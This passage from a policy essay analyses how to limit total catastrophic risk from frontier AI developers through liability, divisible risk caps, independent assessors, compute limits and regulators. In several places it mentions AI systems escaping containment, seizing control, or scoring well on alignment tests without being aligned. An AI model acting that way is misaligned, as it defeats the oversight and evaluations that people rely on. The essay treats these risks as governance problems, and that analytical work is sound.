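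All these routes require some wrongdoing by the developer, or a product defect for which it is strictly liable. The hunters had been careless, and the asbestos employers had broken their duties. A developer with good safeguards could argue that it had done nothing wrong, and courts have not yet settled what counts as reasonable care for a frontier model. Williams and colleagues think a company's position would be especially weak if it had recognised a risk, adopted a safeguard and then dropped it because a competitor had none. The company could hardly claim that a danger it had once guarded against was unforeseeable.

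### When the responsible firm cannot pay

Finding the right defendant achieves little if the damage far exceeds the firm's wealth. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A firm can't pay more than it has, so the victims bear the rest of the loss, and the threat of damages gives the firm no reason to prevent that part.

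Friedman proposes that the other frontier firms cover the excess, in proportion to how risky each is. State guaranty associations in the US already do something similar by making surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that has failed. A firm that might have to pay for a rival's disaster would have a reason to watch the rival, press it to be careful and share safety tools with it.

As an invented example, suppose four firms can each pay up to $100 billion, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a $300 billion catastrophe. If one firm causes a catastrophe, it pays $100 billion and the other three split the remaining $200 billion, paying about $67 billion each. The table shows how this changes a firm's expected payments, ignoring the rare years with more than one catastrophe.

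| | Ordinary liability | Shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly payment for the firm's own catastrophes | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly payment for rivals' catastrophes | None | $2 billion |
| Total | $1 billion | $3 billion |

The total now equals the full harm one firm can expect to cause in a year, but two-thirds of it depends on what rivals do. A firm that halves its own risk directly saves $0.5 billion a year, the same as without the scheme, while its rivals save $1 billion. The scheme therefore works mainly through pressure from rivals, unless a safer firm also gets a smaller share of their bills.

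That depends on measuring riskiness well. Friedman suggests a formula with inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. These mostly measure a firm's size, so a large, careful firm could owe more than a small, reckless one, and better safeguards might not reduce a firm's share.

Friedman considers the objection that firms will take more risks if others share the cost. His main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money. But he worries that bankruptcy could destroy a firm that is close to a safety breakthrough, or pass its technology to a less scrupulous owner. So he also considers letting rivals pay earlier, perhaps through loans that the firm must repay.

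The scheme also can't collect more than the firms can pay. In the example, all four firms together could pay $400 billion, which is 2.5% of the Covid-19 estimate. No court could collect anything after human extinction, and even after a smaller disaster a court might be unable to collect from a foreign developer. The scheme also doesn't reduce the commercial prize for coming first, so firms would still have that reason to race.

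Friedman acknowledges that shared liability has no effect unless a court first finds some firm liable. Congress could make such a finding easier by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even if it passed, judges would still have to decide what each developer owes when several models could have caused the harm.

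## How a limit on total risk could be divided among developers

Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and after a large enough disaster no developer could pay the damages. A government could act earlier by deciding how much total risk the public will accept and allotting each developer a share of it. Setting the same fixed limit for every developer is simpler, but the total risk can then grow as the number of developers grows.

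### Why a limit on each firm does not limit the total

Suppose the public would accept a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that can happen only once, and ten equal firms have independent risks. By the formula for independent risks, each firm's limit p has to satisfy:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 1%, which gives p = 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.1005%

If ten more firms enter under the same individual limit, the total rises to about 1.99%, although all twenty firms obey the rule.

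| Number of firms | Total risk if each runs 0.1005% | Individual limit that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.2008% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.1005% |
| 20 | 1.99% | 0.0502% |
| 50 | 4.90% | 0.0201% |

Real risks overlap, and a regulator won't know by how much. It can still keep the total within 1% by requiring the firms' separate risks to sum to no more than 1%, because the total can never exceed the sum. Each of the ten firms then gets 0.1% instead of the 0.1005% it would get if the risks were independent, so it loses less than half a percent of its allowance. This works only if every possible disaster counts against at least one firm. If an attacker needs two firms' models, and each firm tests only its own, both could leave that attack out of their figures.

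### How regulators divide pollution limits

Since 1970, the United States has controlled air pollution by limiting the total first and then setting limits for each source. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the highest acceptable concentration of each main pollutant in outdoor air. Each state plans how to meet those standards and turns the plan into limits for individual factories and power stations. Regulators also measure the air itself, so they can find out if the individual limits together allow too much pollution.

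The law also limits pollution from new sources. Where the air already fails a standard, a large new factory must arrange for existing polluters to cut at least as much as it will add. Where the air meets the standard, all the new sources together may raise pollution only by a fixed amount above a baseline. That baseline does not move each time a factory opens, so the rule prevents the kind of gradual increase that worries critics of moving baselines in AI.

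Air regulators have also faced the argument that a very small share can be ignored. The EPA lets a factory skip some of the analysis required for a permit if its predicted effect on the air is very small. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down part of this exemption for fine particles. The EPA had conceded that its rule did not let permitting authorities require a full analysis even where a small addition might break the air-quality standard.

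For polluted rivers and lakes, American regulators use an explicit budget:

Total limit = permits for factories and sewage works + allowance for scattered sources such as farms + margin of safety

They can also set aside some of the total for future growth. An AI regulator with a 1% limit might similarly hold back 0.3 percentage points for errors in its estimates and 0.2 for newcomers. Ten existing firms would then get 0.05% each, half what they would get without the reserves.

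Tradable permits make the division of a limit more flexible. In the Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, the US government gave power plants allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, each covering one ton. A plant that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that couldn't. Congress capped the yearly supply at 8.95 million tons from 2010, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. Plants built after the program began received no free allowances and had to buy them, so new plants did not raise the cap.

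A limit on total risk could be divided into permits, each allowing a developer to create a hundredth of a percentage point of risk per year. When probabilities are this small, the total risk is close to the sum of the developers' individual risks. Letting companies trade permits would make sense for loss of control, where it matters little which company's system creates the risk. For misuse, trading could backfire, because attackers would switch to any company that bought permits so it could have weaker safeguards.

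### How regulators charge banks for system-wide risk

Before the financial crisis of 2008, bank regulators mostly asked whether each bank could absorb its own losses, and paid less attention to what would happen if many banks got into trouble together. After the crisis, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed that the banks whose failure would do the most damage must hold extra capital. The surcharge ranges from 1% to 3.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. It depends on the bank's size, complexity, links to other institutions and business abroad, and on how hard the bank would be to replace.

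Economists have proposed more exact ways to measure a bank's contribution. In *Attributing Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions* (2010), Nikola Tarashev, Claudio Borio and Kostas Tsatsaronis used the Shapley value to divide the banking system's expected losses in a severe crisis among banks. They found that a bank's contribution grows faster than its size, so a bank twice as large should face more than twice the charge. Supervisors still use the simpler scores, which don't require a model of every combination of banks.

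The surcharge makes a dangerous bank safer or smaller, but it doesn't cap total risk. A bank's score is also mostly its share of the world total, so if every large bank doubled in size, the scores would hardly change even though the banks could do more damage. A charge on AI developers would have the same flaw if it depended only on each developer's share of the industry's risk.

Some banks also shrink the relevant parts of their business just before the end of the year because they know supervisors will measure them then. An AI developer could likewise improve its monitoring just for an announced inspection, so inspectors would need to come on unpredictable dates.

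### Whom each way of dividing the limit favours

Suppose four developers must share the 1% limit on total risk, and they have 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of all AI use. Equal shares would give each of them 0.25%. Shares proportional to use would give the largest developer 0.5% and the smallest 0.05%. The smallest would then have to be ten times safer than the largest, though its system might be just as likely to escape.

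| Way of dividing the limit | Whom it favours | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Small developers | Split into several companies and claim a share for each |
| Shares by scale or public benefit | Large, established developers | Inflate its user numbers with free accounts, or exaggerate its benefits |
| Auction | Rich developers, and those that can reduce risk cheaply | Buy permits it doesn't need to keep rivals out |
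| Cap on the number of developers | Whoever already has a licence | Rush to qualify before the list closes, then lobby to keep it closed |
| Shares that shrink as firms enter | Newcomers | Sponsor new entrants to shrink its rivals' shares |

Giving larger developers larger shares of the limit would be a bad choice during a race because it would reward growth. A related problem arose in the first phase of Europe's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, when governments handed out permits largely according to how much companies were expected to emit. The forecasts were too high, and the price of a permit fell almost to zero.

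Auctioning risk permits would keep the limit on total risk fixed when new firms enter and would raise money for the public. But the highest bidder might be the firm that expects to gain the most from winning the race, and its bid would not account for the losses a disaster would impose on everyone else. A limit on how many permits one company may hold would make hoarding harder.

A cap on the number of developers limits total risk only if each licensed developer also has its own risk limit. Ten licences with a limit of 0.1005% each would keep the total within its limit, but they would also protect ten companies from competition. Firms might also race less hard if there were fewer of them, although Gan's and Polborn's models give conflicting results on this.

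Shrinking each firm's share as new firms enter protects the public without closing the market, but it burdens existing firms that have done nothing wrong. If the number of firms grows from ten to twenty, each existing firm must halve its risk, and it may not know how. Existing firms would have a strong reason to lobby against newcomers. A reserve like the one for rivers would reduce this problem, since the first few entrants could draw on it. For loss of control, the most workable starting point seems to be equal shares combined with a reserve, with all companies under common ownership treated as one. Once the reserve was empty, a newcomer would have to buy part of an existing firm's share.

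However the limit is divided, each developer would gain by understating its risk. American power plants must have instruments that continuously record their sulphur emissions, but no such instrument exists for AI risk, so how well any scheme works depends on who estimates the risk.

### The AI Futures Project's scheme

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, would give that job to outsiders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, call the scheme their best guess at the ideal regulation, though they would start with simpler measures while governments prepare for it. It has four steps:

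1. The government requires frontier companies to admit several independent assessors, each with an employee's level of access.
2. Each assessor estimates the existential risk a company will create over a coming period.
3. A weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company, becomes the company's official figure.
4. The government makes every company stay below a cap, such as 1% a month.

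Gan's figures of 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from an example by Lifland and colleagues. They suppose the scheme could reduce that chance to around 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. With three companies, that is roughly a 1% risk per company per month, which they admit is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

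They derive each company's cap from a limit on total risk, but a government that enforced only the caps could still lose control of the total. The table assumes that every company runs a risk of exactly 1% a month and that the risks are independent.

| Number of companies | Length of the period | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 41.9% |
| 4 | 18 months | 51.5% |
| 3 | 30 months | 59.5% |

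The last row matters because the scheme would probably slow the companies down. If it delayed them by a year, the monthly cap would have to fall to about 0.57% to keep the total risk at 40%. A government would therefore need to set a limit on total risk for the whole period and recalculate the monthly cap whenever the number of companies or the expected finishing date changed.

Lifland and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting the target at the level of risk the US could achieve alone if other countries regulate badly. The US could then relax the target if China sped up. This applies the small-share argument to countries, since the target would depend on what a rival does as well as on how much risk the public will accept.

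The choice of average also affects whether a company passes. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.7% and the company fails. The geometric average, which is the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, is 1%. Disagreements this large are quite likely, and with an ordinary average one very pessimistic assessor alone could stop a company.

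The scheme's main advantage is that it rewards whatever makes a company safer. A company could earn more room under the limit by using a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. A limit on computing power, by contrast, would be the same for a careful company and a careless one of the same size.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Companies would press the assessors to call their systems safe. A hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias. A cap on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to fund long-term safety research. And an assessment of one company can miss the danger that company creates by developing models that rivals then steal or copy.

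### Whether anyone counts the total now

None of the main existing arrangements adds up the risk from all developers. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges its own models against them. A template framework from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, likewise describes how a single developer would identify, analyse and accept risk.

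The Code also relaxes its requirement for outside evaluation if a new model is at least as safe as one that has passed a full assessment. This is a sensible way to decide how closely to inspect the new model, but a second, equally safe model may add as much risk as the first.

Signatories to the Code report to the European AI Office, which could in principle compare their reports and estimate the total risk, but the Code sets no limit on total risk for the office to enforce.

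The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same gap. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it with the US president on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
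- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. Each layer concerns one company, so six auditors could each find their own client's risk acceptable, and nobody would be responsible for adding up the six results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could discuss total risk there. But rivals that divide a risk limit among themselves are also deciding how much each may do and who may enter the market, which could break competition law. Gan notes that lawyers have already raised this concern about the meetings, even though the accord covers only safety controls.

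These arrangements follow ordinary risk management practice. Ziosi and colleagues explain that an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the risk and reduces it until it meets those criteria. Ten organisations can each follow this process properly even if no one has set a criterion for their combined risk.

The closest thing to a shared account of risk is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In this pilot, one assessor examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. It is a useful model because the companies did not each choose their own assessor and method. But Lifland and colleagues point out that the report gives no numerical estimates of risk, so its findings can't be added up.

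### Why nobody can yet measure such small risks

A yearly limit of 0.1005% allows each company an average of about one disaster in a thousand years. Experience can't confirm in time that companies meet this limit. To be 95% confident that the risk is below it, an observer would need about 2,980 company-years without a disaster, which would take ten companies 298 years even if their models never changed.

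Assessors therefore have to rely on tests and arguments, which are far from giving a precise number, as METR's work with Anthropic shows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) considered the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

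They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A method that might miss a high risk can't be used to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%, which is the difference between keeping within the limit and using two companies' shares. An estimate that depends on the model's limited abilities also goes out of date when the company builds a more capable model.

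The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

Anthropic states its own conclusions in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If the first phrase means 5% and the second means 60%, the chance of unmitigated misalignment is 5% × 40%, or 2%, about twenty times the limit. If they mean 0.1% and 75%, the chance is 0.025%, a quarter of the limit. Either reading fits the wording, so ten companies that each report a "low" risk have not shown that the total is low.

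The ratings also change. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also became less confident about known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters. A regulator keeping a running total of risk would have had the wrong figure for those eleven months.

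Better access to a developer's private data helps outside assessors, but the developer may not want that data published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Even with that evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

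Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is hard to set a confident upper bound on the risk even for a period of months, and worries that plans for auditors to verify safety claims are advancing faster than the science.

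### Limits that do not need a probability

A government could instead require every developer to meet the same safety standard. This works better against misuse, because attackers look for the weakest safeguards. Inspectors don't need to agree on the chance of a disaster before checking whether a company has filters, tests them and protects its model weights.

A standard can also require a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI has begun to use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), regulators could use it to check compliance, and outsiders could search it for mistakes. The argument may have flaws that a reader couldn't see from a single number.

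A common standard still doesn't limit the total. Twenty companies that meet it can pose about twice as much risk of losing control as ten. A regulator could compensate by tightening the standard when the number of companies passes certain levels, even if it had to guess by how much. American air regulators combine the two approaches in a similar way, requiring large new sources of pollution to install good controls even where the air is clean.

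Computing power is easier to measure than risk. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use it and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then move computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to set up something more durable.

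A percentage cap has the same weakness as a limit on each firm. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research. If its total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan's model assumes, it will have four times as much after a year. A 15% cap would then allow the company to use the equivalent of 60% of its original total for this research, nearly as much as before the cap. New companies would further increase the computing power used for capability research.

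An absolute limit on the whole industry's research computing would avoid this, and a regulator could divide it among developers or auction it, as regulators have done with sulphur emissions. But the same amount of computing can do more as methods improve, and a careless company can create more danger with it than a careful one. The regulator could measure computing use, but it would have to keep checking whether the limit still corresponded to risk.

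### Who could keep the overall account

One body would have to collect each company's results, put them on a common scale and look for flaws that several companies share. It would also need to account for downloadable models and decide what happens when a new company enters.

An industry body would have the expertise to divide the limit and could move quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the US administration might soon converge on a regulator like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. But a company that won't publish evidence for fear of helping competitors is unlikely to give it to an organisation those competitors help to run, unless strict rules keep members away from the files. The members might also prefer a high limit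 on total risk.

Independent assessors can compare several companies, as METR has done, but they depend on the companies for access and can't make any of them stop. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), evaluators could not block a model's release under OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules. Anthropic's proposal eight days later would have let the government block or reverse releases that failed its tests.

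An assessor that finds the total limit exceeded must be able to make at least one company reduce its risk. The best arrangement is probably for independent assessors to estimate the risk and for a government agency to set the total limit, divide it among companies and enforce each share. Publishing the method and letting companies appeal would make it harder for the agency to single one out. An American agency would still cover only companies within its jurisdiction, so it would need to subtract an estimate of foreign developers' risk from the total before dividing the rest.

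An agency could start keeping an account of total risk before anyone can estimate the probabilities reliably. It could record how many models have passed each capability threshold, using the same definition for all of them. For each model, it could also record the safeguards, whether the weights are public, and how often containment has failed. These records would show if the number of dangerous models had doubled while every company still reported that its own risk was low, although they could not be added up to a percentage.
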